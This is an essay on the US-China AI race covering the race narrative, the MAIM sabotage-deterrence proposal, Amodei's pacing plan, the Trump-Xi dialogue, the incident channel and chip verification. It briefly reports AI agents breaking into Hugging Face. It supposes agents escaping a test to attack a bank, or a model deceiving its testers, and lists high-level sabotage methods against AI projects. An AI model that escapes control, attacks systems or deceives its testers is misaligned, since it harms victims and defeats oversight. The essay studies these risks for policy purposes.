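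Opponents of SB 1047, a Californian bill, did conflate the two contests that year. The bill would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website which warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, had already called Chinese "global dominance" the single greatest risk of AI in an essay against safety regulation. The bill covered the powerful models that a race to transformative AI would produce, so the argument opposed safeguards where they matter most. Those safeguards would probably have cost little, if Alexander is right that the main American safety proposals would add about 1 per cent to the cost of training a leading model.

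The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI, ran a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post. "America Must Win the AI War," he told the new president, with a link to a five-point plan. The slogan suggests the race to transformative AI, because a war has a winner and an end. But Wang had described ordinary military rivalry to a House subcommittee, saying that the country quickest to "integrate new technology into war-fighting wins". Buying more military AI is a reasonable response to falling behind in that rivalry. Such purchases were also good for Scale, which had received a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. Wang plainly knew about the danger the slogan left out, because he joined Hendrycks and Schmidt in 2025 in warning that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

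OpenAI's 2025 submission to the White House, which was then preparing an AI plan, is a clearer case of confusing the two contests. The company wanted American AI to prevail over "autocratic, authoritarian AI" built under the Chinese Communist Party. The publication Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China and found that OpenAI invoked it in every proposal, including faster construction of data centres, more use of AI in government and looser copyright limits on training data. More government use would help in conventional rivalry, and new data centres would help in both contests. Looser copyright limits might improve American models and would save OpenAI money. But none of the three would make a powerful system easier to control, and OpenAI was founded to build AGI.

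Senators from both parties used similar language. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz said that America "has to beat China in the AI race", and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China", according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). Altman told the senators that he wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". That is a fair request in conventional rivalry, where a good rule often causes little delay. In a race to transformative AI, slowing down may be the main safety measure, and Altman's condition would rule it out.

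The White House published its AI Action Plan that July under the title "Winning the Race". The plan opens by declaring "a race to achieve global dominance". In the next sentence, which Arbel and Tokson quote, the prizes for having the largest AI ecosystem are setting global standards and "broad economic and military benefits". These prizes belong to conventional rivalry, although the opening phrase sounds like the race to transformative AI. Most of the plan's remedies, including faster building permits, more government purchases and wide adoption of American technology abroad, also fit conventional rivalry.

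The plan was therefore more coherent than its title suggested. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) reports that national security experts objected when the administration resumed sales of H20 chips to China at about the same time. Such sales make no sense in a race for permanent dominance, but they can make sense for a country that wants the world to depend on its technology. Deregulation fits less well. Trump had already revoked Joe Biden's executive order requiring AI companies to report basic safety information, but lifting that duty from a few frontier developers does little to help a hospital adopt AI.

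Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has stated a premise that the race argument usually leaves out. When he ordered the integration of AI into a range of military systems, he said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He may well be right about software that sorts satellite pictures. But if a system were powerful enough to decide a war by itself, imperfect alignment could mean that nobody controls it, and speed would be a poor reason to accept that risk.

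In September 2026, soon after Amodei had called on the industry to pace itself, Trump summed up the race argument as "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues quote this from a New York Times report on his view that a smart president was all that AI needed to restrain it. The slogan makes sense only if winning settles something for good, as it would in the race to transformative AI. Yet Trump wanted to keep going as before and dismissed the fear that AI could destroy humanity as a myth. He thus accepted the full prize of that race as real while denying its main danger, which is the inconsistency that Alexander describes.

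### Who benefits from the story

In *When the Chips Are Down*, a working paper posted on the research repository SSRN in April 2026, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim traced how technology companies had used the story of a race with China to promote export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. Lu's article in Transformer, which draws heavily on the paper, follows that story from 2017 through testimony, advertisements, lobbying, government contracts and political appointments.

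In this account, different groups used much the same race argument to ask for different things. Zuckerberg used it to argue against regulation. Defence suppliers then used it to argue for more military AI, and the Pentagon's annual AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Palantir, which sells data analysis software to armed forces, won contracts worth up to $10 billion during this period.

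Under Biden, a group of researchers, investors and foundations persuaded officials that AGI might come soon and suddenly, and that the first country to have it would keep a lasting advantage. Those officials tried to slow China down by restricting its access to chips. Under Trump, a different group of investors and companies with close ties to the White House used the race to justify deregulation and exports.

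The distinction between the two contests partly explains why the race argument has been used to support opposite policies. Amodei wants tighter chip controls because he thinks China could overtake America "economically and militarily" if it built powerful AI first. Nvidia calls such controls "misguided" and says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* similarly distinguishes military from economic victory. A country preparing for a war fought with AI has reason to guard its best systems closely, but economic victory is more like securing oil than building nuclear weapons. Amodei and Nvidia each propose a policy that fits the contest they have in mind. Each policy would also benefit the company behind it, because the controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors and reduce Nvidia's sales.

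Lu gives one example in which the race argument seems to have been used simply to raise money. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report she cites, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Nine years later, there is still no public evidence of such a project.

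*Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) reviews academic and policy writing and finds critics who thought the narrative exaggerated China's abilities and served technology firms and defence contractors. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the fusion of economic and security goals a "critical asset" for American AI companies because it brings them government patronage. Rendall and colleagues see a historical pattern in which groups with privileged information and a narrow interest in competition have exaggerated foreign threats.

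This kind of evidence can show that companies made the race argument and gained from it, but it cannot easily show that the argument changed what officials did. U.S. officials had their own reasons to worry after China announced in 2017 that it meant to lead the world in AI, and a claim that benefits a company may also be true. The Transformer article gives many examples but no comparison with industries that lobby without mentioning China, which would help to show how much the argument adds. A stronger test would compare similar bills to see whether legislators dropped more of them when lobbyists raised China.

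The study also has ties to the dispute through Hashim, who edits Transformer, which published the article. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation that the article names among those that shaped Biden's approach. The article discloses this funding, which would if anything have given Lu a reason to leave the foundation out.

### Whether the story can cause the race

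In a 2026 book chapter, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", as Rendall and colleagues quote him, and that telling it could make it come true. This could happen whatever the motives of those telling it, because a sincere warning would have the same effect in Beijing as a cynical one.

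The earlier trust dilemma example shows how this could happen. With a 25 per cent risk of catastrophe, a state should hold back only if it is at least 60 per cent sure that its rival will do the same. Suppose Chinese leaders put the chance of American restraint at 70 per cent, then read that the United States is in a race for global dominance and lower their estimate to 50. Racing is now their better choice, though only their opinion of American intentions has changed. When Washington sees them start, its original claim that there was a race will look correct.

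Samm Sacks, a scholar of Chinese technology policy at the think tank New America, saw something like the first step of this process at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which she was attending when the White House released its Action Plan. A Chinese participant told her meeting that the plan's opening line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one remark, but it shows how an American slogan might weaken Chinese officials and advisers who favour restraint.

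The story could also do harm without any Chinese response. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) warned that a race, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality", makes precautions and cooperation between research groups less likely. If American developers cut their testing because they believe that China is close behind, they take on the risks of a race even though China may not be racing. Contributors to *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), an essay collection from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, make the same general point. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, they think the framing's accuracy matters less than its potential to be self-fulfilling.

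There is little evidence so far that China has reacted to American talk of a race. Americans have described AI as a race with China since 2017, yet Beijing chose to limit its imports of H200 chips, and there are few signs of a Chinese sprint to AGI, as discussed in the previous section. Chinese leaders probably pay more attention to American chip controls and data centres than to slogans. If they did begin a crash programme, it would be hard to tell whether they were responding to years of hostile speeches, which would confirm Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim, or to something else, such as an American announcement of fully automated AI research.

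The race story also has not prevented the two governments from talking, though it has made such talks more awkward for American politicians. In spring 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders discussed international regulation with two Chinese scientists at a public event, and critics accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Treasury Secretary Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any nation but the United States set the global standard. By September he was negotiating with Chinese officials over a channel for AI incidents.

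### The renaming of AI

Since September 2026 the Trump administration has made the two contests harder to discuss by calling all AI "super intelligence". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes this as the president's "new and preferred term for the technology". But superintelligence was already the name for the kind of AI that might win a race permanently or escape everyone's control. If the term also covers a program that answers customers' emails, people have to specify which kind they mean.

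The Future of Life Institute is campaigning to prohibit superintelligence until it is safe. In the administration's vocabulary, that sounds like a demand to ban the whole AI industry. An official who says that America must win the race for "super intelligence" may be talking about exports or about world domination, and can switch between the two without changing the wording. Readers can look for the two-word spelling, but listeners at a congressional hearing can't, because both spellings sound the same.

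Trump's own slogan changed accordingly. In September he said that whoever wins AI wins. Frudd reported that after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump told journalists that "whoever wins SI wins". Unlike "AI", the term "SI" itself suggests how powerful the technology will be, which makes the leap from ordinary technology to final victory easier to miss. Trump may have chosen the term simply because it sounds grander, not to confuse anyone.

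The White House said that both countries had agreed to the term "Super Intelligence" and would hold a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". China's statement of 26 September called the same talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026). Reuters reported that Beijing valued Washington's use of the new term, a polite response that does not amount to adopting it.

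Using different names could cause problems if the two sides ever draft an agreement. A joint promise to be careful with "super intelligence" might cover every chatbot in the American version. China uses "AI" for the technology in general, which leaves it free to use another word for machines that surpass people, but its term for general AI can mean either AGI or a system with many uses. A promise about general AI might therefore cover very little in the Chinese version. The negotiators could avoid these problems by defining what a system can do instead of relying on its name.

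### What the critics can get wrong

Many people who warn about China believe what they say. Lu accepts that some are "true believers with legitimate concerns", and Rendall and colleagues think that some speakers believe their own story while others may be inflating the threat. Axios reporters found that Biden's senior officials spoke even more bluntly about China in private than in public. The officials said they had calculated every move to keep China from "beating us to the AI punch". They were probably sincere, since they made the same argument in private, where they had no audience to impress.

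How others should answer the race argument depends partly on whether the person making it is sincere, though sincerity does not make the argument sound. A lobbyist who only wants lower costs will look for another argument if this one fails. An official who sincerely fears a Chinese AGI might change course on learning that Beijing is limiting chip imports, or might support safety rules that applied to both countries. Amodei's proposal to pace the industry is some evidence that he is sincere, since it would restrict his own company too, though he would still keep a lead over China.

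A more substantial reply is that China's gains would matter even if nobody ever built AGI. Chan told the House select committee on China in April 2026 that the United States "would hold the decisive advantage" if everything came down to compute and the race to AGI, but he does not think it does. In Capelouto (2026), *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash*, he argues that the country that best turns AI into broad economic and social gains will eventually win, and he supports export controls, help with data centres and American open models. These policies would also help in a long rivalry, so he can defend them without assuming that either country will win permanently.

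Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) adds that American debates focus on chips, frontier models and cloud computing, where the United States is strong, and too little on raw materials, future 6G mobile networks and devices that run AI themselves, where China could capture large markets. If Rhodium is right, talk of a race to AGI may lead Washington to underestimate China. If the United States focuses only on the frontier, it could keep its lead there while China supplied most of the world's robots and networks.

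People who warn of a race that everyone loses can also misuse the distinction between the contests. They may fairly show that China is not sprinting towards AGI, then write as if China therefore posed no threat at all. In October 2026, *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, called the China threat "nothing more than a performative manipulation" by company heads and officials. It reasonably argues that hostile talk does harm, citing how an earlier American campaign against Chinese espionage, the China Initiative, discouraged scientific exchange and disrupted people's lives.

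But ordinary security concerns do not depend on AGI. China could use existing AI to find weaknesses in American networks or to direct drones in a war over Taiwan, and the United States would have reason to prepare for both even if everyone agreed that superintelligence was impossible. The opinion piece concedes that AI has helped armed forces find and attack targets quickly.

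## Attempts to compete in one contest and restrain the other

The United States could prepare for Chinese cyberattacks and drones and still try to prevent a race to superintelligence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out a plan for doing both. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, and Eric Schmidt used to run Google. Two months before the paper was published, Alexandr Wang bought the advertisement telling Trump to win the "AI war."

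*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that the United States compete hard in conventional rivalry by adopting AI weapons, making advanced chips at home and admitting more AI scientists from abroad. It proposes tracking chips and guarding model weights to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and small hostile states. To prevent a race for dominance between the great powers, it relies on the threat that rivals will sabotage any state's attempt to build superintelligence alone. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutually assured destruction.

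### How sabotage is meant to deter

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state would want to stop a rival from building superintelligence whether or not the rival could control it. The state could act quietly at first and escalate if that failed.

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages, hacking their phones |
| Covert sabotage | Corrupting training data, making chips fail more often |
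| Open cyberattack | Deleting code, disabling a data centre's cooling or power |
| Physical attack | Striking data centres or their power plants |
| Wider hostilities | Threatening targets that have nothing to do with AI |

Covert sabotage could be hard to notice because a training run can produce a disappointing model without any interference. A developer might blame its own engineers. Hendrycks and colleagues compare such sabotage to Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities.

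They think a state could not protect its project well enough to ignore the threat. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and could raise the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars. It would still be exposed to hackers and disloyal staff, and a rival could sabotage it during construction.

On this account the deterrent already exists, because data centres are already vulnerable, but governments would have to maintain it. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences so that each stayed exposed to the other's retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a similar understanding not to fortify data centres. They would also put large data centres far from cities and have each government make clear which actions would lead to which response. They intend the standoff to buy time for inspections,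 after which states could develop more capable AI with less fear of each other. They don't expect the standoff to last for decades.

They prefer this to a voluntary pause, because armed forces want some of the abilities that would trigger one, such as hacking. They also reject a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, because China could see it by satellite and would respond. Their standard for acceptable risk is very strict. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton said the chance of igniting the atmosphere had to be below three in a million. A 10 per cent risk of losing control of AI, which they fear officials might accept in a race, is more than 30,000 times that limit.

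### Where the threat could fail

Deterrence works only if a state expects to lose more from sabotage than it could gain by racing. In the earlier example with a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, a state gets 7 from racing alone and 5 from mutual restraint. If sabotage would leave it with nothing, the threat deters it when the chance of successful sabotage is above two in seven, or 28.6 per cent. A rival with a 60 per cent chance of noticing the project, a 70 per cent chance of then deciding to attack and a 70 per cent chance of succeeding would have a 29.4 per cent chance overall, just above that threshold.

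A rival that often attacks the wrong projects gives others less reason to hold back. If the rival also has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly attacking a state that is holding back, the value of restraint falls to 4, and the rival's chance of stopping a state that is racing must exceed 43 per cent for restraint to be the better choice. This calculation leaves out the risk of war.

Detection is therefore central, and Hendrycks and colleagues are optimistic about it. They write that a single unknown flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, an office messaging program, would be enough to spy on most AI companies. But AI companies now have models that can search for flaws in the software they use. Satellites can find large data centres but can't show what the models inside are doing.

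Better security would also weaken the deterrent. Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to protect their model weights from terrorists, yet MAIM requires the same companies to remain open to attack by a foreign state. Some level of security might stop a small terrorist group but not Chinese intelligence, though that would be an odd goal for an American government. Aschenbrenner wants security strong enough to keep China out, which would protect the American lead and remove much of China's ability to deter.

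It is also unclear which projects should provoke an attack. The main danger in the paper is an "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research as distinct from research in which AI assists people. Anthropic's figure of 26 per cent for the work that Claude leads is well short of full autonomy. But the share could rise a few points at a time, and no single increase would seem to justify bombing a data centre. A rival that attacked at 50 per cent would be punishing a company for something many others were doing, but by 95 per cent research might already be going 20 times as fast.

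Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's main objection to deterrence is the risk of escalation. If AI projects became resistant to hacking and other sabotage, states could stop them only with missiles, and they consider a balance that depends on missile attacks dangerously unstable. They also doubt that sabotage could permanently stop AI progress, though it might delay the most advanced systems. They still find deterrence promising because it leads each side to slow the other down instead of speeding up itself.

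Covert sabotage may also fail to deter, because a developer that never learns someone ruined its training run has no reason to fear trying again. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that each side's willingness to attack must be common knowledge, but a government that announced it had damaged an American data centre would invite retaliation.

The claim that MAIM already restrains the great powers looks doubtful in late 2026. OpenAI has openly set a date for automating AI research, which a company would be unlikely to do if it expected foreign sabotage in response. Beijing does not seem to believe that an American company is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and a government will not risk war to stop something it doesn't expect. MAIM could become real if Chinese leaders changed their minds, but they would then be making their first threats in a hurry, without the understandings that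 are supposed to keep the standoff safe.

### Slowing down while staying ahead

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed slowing the development of the most capable models while keeping the American lead over China. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) lists his three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for others, and Altman promised OpenAI would do the same.

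Amodei would let democracies slow down only by as much as their lead. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and halve their speed while Chinese companies keep theirs. The Chinese companies catch up after 12 months. The American companies make six months of progress in that time, which gives them six extra months for safety work. A gentler slowdown would last longer but gain the same six months, because the extra time always equals the lead.

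This explains why Amodei also wants tighter chip controls. If the controls slowed Chinese progress by a quarter, the lead in this example would last 24 months instead of 12, giving the Americans another year to work on safety. The lead might last even longer if Chinese developers depend on copying American models, since they would then have less to copy. However, estimates of the lead range from two to twelve months, so nobody can say how much time the Americans would have.

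Qian doubts that Washington would ever use its lead to slow down. People there told Qian that the country needed stricter export controls to get far enough ahead to feel comfortable slowing down, but nobody could say how far that was. Amodei's essay calls for a lead "as large as possible". Without a specific target, people can always object to slowing down by saying that the country must get further ahead first.

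Qian believes much of the fear of a Chinese surge rests on advantages that would matter little during a slowdown. Industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity, and abundant power cannot replace missing chips. China also has no obvious advantage in data, since only about 1.1 per cent of web content is in Chinese and both countries' developers train largely on the same internet. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

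These points make a brief slowdown look safer than its opponents suggest, but they don't establish how long it could last, because China could build more chip factories in the meantime. A government could partly answer Qian by committing in advance to slow down whenever, for example, its own evaluations put its lead above six months. Amodei's opponents could then argue about the threshold instead of asking for an ever larger lead.

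*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds a contradiction in Amodei's essay. Amodei warns that AI could escape human control, but also that China would use it to dominate democracies, which assumes that China could control it. This criticism is not quite fair, because the passage Bauschard quotes considers both outcomes. Amodei says first that Chinese projects would risk misaligned AI, and then that China could dominate militarily "even if they avoid those risks". His description of American companies as "carefully preventing" the same risks is harder to accept, since OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier.

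Bauschard's stronger objection is that an overwhelming American lead might provoke China into acting against Taiwan or disrupting American AI projects. Amodei thinks a large lead would allow the United States to be cautious, but Hendrycks and colleagues say that superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI. If they are right, Amodei's plan would be safest with a lead big enough to allow some testing but too small to frighten China, and it is far from certain that such a lead exists.

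The plan's third step also needs Beijing's cooperation, which is hard to reconcile with the chip controls. Those controls are supposed to make the first two steps feasible, and they would have to continue until Beijing agreed. A country can negotiate with a rival it is trying to weaken, as the United States did throughout the Cold War. But Beijing would want to know whether the controls would end once it had accepted limits, and a promise to keep the lead as large as possible suggests that they would not.

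### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The two governments have so far attempted much less than either proposal calls for. Their officials held a first meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and discussed risks and global governance, according to *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (Sun, 2026).

That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and agreed that humans, not AI, would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (Nover, 2024) notes that the two countries had never agreed on this before. *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (Free Malaysia Today, 2024) quotes an American remark presenting the agreement as proof that they could work together responsibly "even with the competition".

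The promise is a limited precedent for an agreement not to build superintelligence. Neither leader gave up anything he was likely to want, because few rulers wish to hand a machine the power to start a nuclear war. The two sides could also manage without inspections, because a government would gain little by secretly breaking the promise, whereas someone who secretly built superintelligence might gain a great deal.

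Donald Trump discussed AI with Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that they agreed to hold talks between their governments, and the Chinese foreign ministry spoke of both promoting AI development and improving its governance. According to The Wire China, American media had reported that the planned topics were unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons, and misuse of open-source tools by non-state groups. The first is at least related to loss of control, but the list did not include the speed at which companies build more capable models.

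When Xi visited Washington in September, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two announcements, which are almost identical apart from the American use of "super intelligence". The governments disagreed more about what the talks might lead to. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said on 28 September that the United Nations should have a central role in governing AI, according to Xinhua.

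Even the timetable for the new dialogue was vague. On 8 October a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when it would first meet, and a spokeswoman referred the question to another department, according to Wallstreetcn (2026), a Chinese financial news service. United Daily News (2026), a Taiwanese newspaper, counts the September talks as the first session and reports that the two governments set the next one for 27 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng lead the dialogue, and their staffs have prepared it as part of the trade negotiations. This gives the dialogue access to powerful officials, but it also ties AI safety to tariffs and farm exports, so a trade dispute could hold up the AI talks as well as the trade talks.

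In New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue was a way to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He wanted the two countries to compare methods for testing models and to show that they could "reconcile the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership", The Straits Times reported. Six days later, the US government tightened its chip controls, and Beijing threatened countermeasures.

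At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump then told the other leaders, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI" (The Daily Jagran, 2026). He also said AI had "some bad elements" that required care. The next day he announced "joint guardrails" with Xi. Frudd quotes him as saying that both men wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not ones that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

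The two positions are compatible if Trump objects to rules made by international bodies but not to rules he negotiates with Xi himself. KJZZ quoted him as saying "the two of us" when he spoke of the guardrails. That was a real change for a president who had argued that regulation would help China win. But he gave no details, and a limit on frontier models might well count as destroying trillions of dollars of value.

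### Two accounts of the military understanding

The most specific result of the Shenzhen meeting concerns military AI, and only the American side has described it. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that neither government put it in a written statement after the talks. The Chinese wording below comes from Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

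| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Bessent's television interview, 20 November | Official report of what Xi told Trump, 19 November |
| Role of humans | "Always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" | "Ensure that AI remains under human control" |
| Military limits | No "major" operation without a human | None mentioned |
| Competition | The United States "must stay ahead" | Not mentioned |

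The accounts do not contradict each other, but nothing in the Chinese one indicates that any military rule had changed. The Chinese account is also broader, since keeping AI under human control would also cover a civilian system that escaped from its developer.

Bessent has spoken both of a human in "any" military decision and of a human in every "major" operation. The "major" wording is much easier to accept, because generals already approve major operations, while "any" is a demanding rule that might be broken by air defences that fire automatically at incoming missiles. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether one approval for a whole operation would be enough or whether a commander would have to confirm each strike. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the understanding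 would work or how anyone would monitor it.

The details matter because a person can be involved without deciding much. If a system recommends 300 targets an hour and one officer approves them, the officer has 12 seconds for each. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, told VOA that the Chinese army has sought to use AI to act faster than its opponents. He fears that without clear limits, commanders under pressure will come to rely on the machine's recommendations. The American military has the same incentive to act faster, and it is asking Congress for far more money for autonomous weapons.

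In the same interview, Bessent said that "any SI-based attack" comes from Chinese models and that the best defence against cyberattacks is for American laboratories to remain at the frontier. The first claim is wrong, because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face four months earlier. The second could be right about defence against ordinary hackers, but it makes a problem in conventional rivalry a reason to build ever more capable models.

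None of the agreements limits the development of more capable AI. The military understanding, if it holds, restrains part of conventional rivalry but not the race to transformative AI. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed nearly the reverse, that states compete over AI weapons and restrain the development of superintelligence. Governments may have begun with military decisions because war is a familiar danger and a promise about it costs American companies nothing.

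### An alarm line with little to report

The incident channel could do more than the other steps to make a race less dangerous, though it would not slow one. Suppose an American company's AI agents escaped during a test and attacked a Chinese bank. Beijing would see an attack coming from American computers. A prompt call from Washington might persuade Beijing that nobody had ordered the attack, and would give the bank a chance to defend itself.

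For that to happen, the US government would have to know about the incident. In the Hugging Face case, even OpenAI found out late, so the government could not have given an earlier warning unless it had discovered the agents' role on its own. *美中AI安全沟通渠道须具备什么要素*, a commentary by 李 and 赫德林 in a Singaporean newspaper, points out that no US federal law explicitly requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Some states have such laws, but federal bills have stalled. The voluntary accord that Trump signed with AI companies in September commits them to finding and fixing safety problems, but it sets no deadline and does not require them to tell a regulator.

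The two governments have not said publicly what counts as an incident either. In talks before the September summit, American officials proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan. Such alerts would probably cover an attack on a power grid, but they might leave out a model that deceived its testers and was stopped before it did any damage. Other developers would benefit most from warnings about that kind of case. Each government also has a reason not to report failures, because doing so would reveal what its companies' models can do.

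It is unclear whether the channel is operating yet. VOA noted that Bessent did not say on 10 November whether it was. After the Shenzhen meeting, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the two sides had agreed in principle to explore the channel, but that its scope and operation were still unclear. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told the newspaper that an important test was whether the leaders' earlier agreements would become working arrangements. Trump and Xi could take this up at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, where they are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026, according to Sky News Arabia (2026). The trade truce between the two countries expires less than four weeks later.

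### What inspectors would need to see

A limit on the race itself would require much more than a telephone line, because each government would have to know where the other's chips were, how they were connected and what they were being used for. Hendrycks and colleagues propose tools for keeping chips away from smugglers, and several of these tools could also help to verify compliance with a treaty.

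The simplest is to make chips report where they are. A signal cannot travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second. If a chip answers a message from a known location within two thousandths of a second, the chip must be within 300 kilometres of that location, and replies to several locations narrow the area down. Inspectors could also put sealed cameras inside data centres, as nuclear inspectors do at nuclear sites, and watch the destruction of old chips to make sure nobody resells them. Chips could also be designed so that they cannot connect to large numbers of other chips, or train models, without permission. Hendrycks and colleagues think an update to the chips' built-in software could provide much of this.

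Chip counts would have to be very accurate. If inspectors accounted for 90 per cent of a million H200s, the missing 100,000 could still complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about a month. China would also have to install similar controls on its own chips, which make up a growing share of its supply. Bessent said in November that Chinese buyers had placed few orders for the H200 as their country tried to build its own industry, so an update from Nvidia would reach only some of the relevant computing power.

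Knowing what the chips are doing is harder. A rule against large training runs is based on the assumption that developers make most of their progress by training new models from scratch on vast amounts of text. Qian cites estimates by SemiAnalysis, a research firm, that this initial training took 67 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power in early 2024 and would take 7 per cent by late 2026. Later training, which improves an existing model, was expected to rise from about 5 to 55 per cent. In much of this later training, a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. While attempting them, it looks much like a model serving customers, as does a model doing automated AI research. An inspector who watched only for huge initial runs would miss a large and growing part of the race.

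Hendrycks and colleagues suggest having an AI inspect developers so that foreign inspectors don't learn their secrets. The AI would examine everything on site and report only whether the developer had followed the rules. They call the idea speculative. Both governments would have to trust a program that one of them, or a company in one of them, had probably built. The governments could build it together and each keep a copy to test, but neither could be sure the other hadn't found a way to fool it.

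MAIM's need for verification also weakens one of Hendrycks and colleagues' objections to a negotiated pause, that the treaty would be toothless because nobody could check compliance. A government that threatens to sabotage dangerous projects must be able to tell them from harmless ones, or it will attack the wrong data centres. Inspections good enough to make MAIM safe would be close to good enough for a treaty. The threat of sabotage might then enforce the treaty, which is roughly how Hendrycks and colleagues expect their standoff to develop.

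A country that won the race would also need inspections, because its rival could keep working and might build something dangerous a year later in its hurry to catch up. The winner would have to check that the rival had stopped, or be ready to attack it whenever it seemed to have started again. American officials who want to win the race therefore have as much reason to fund research on verification as those who want no race at all.
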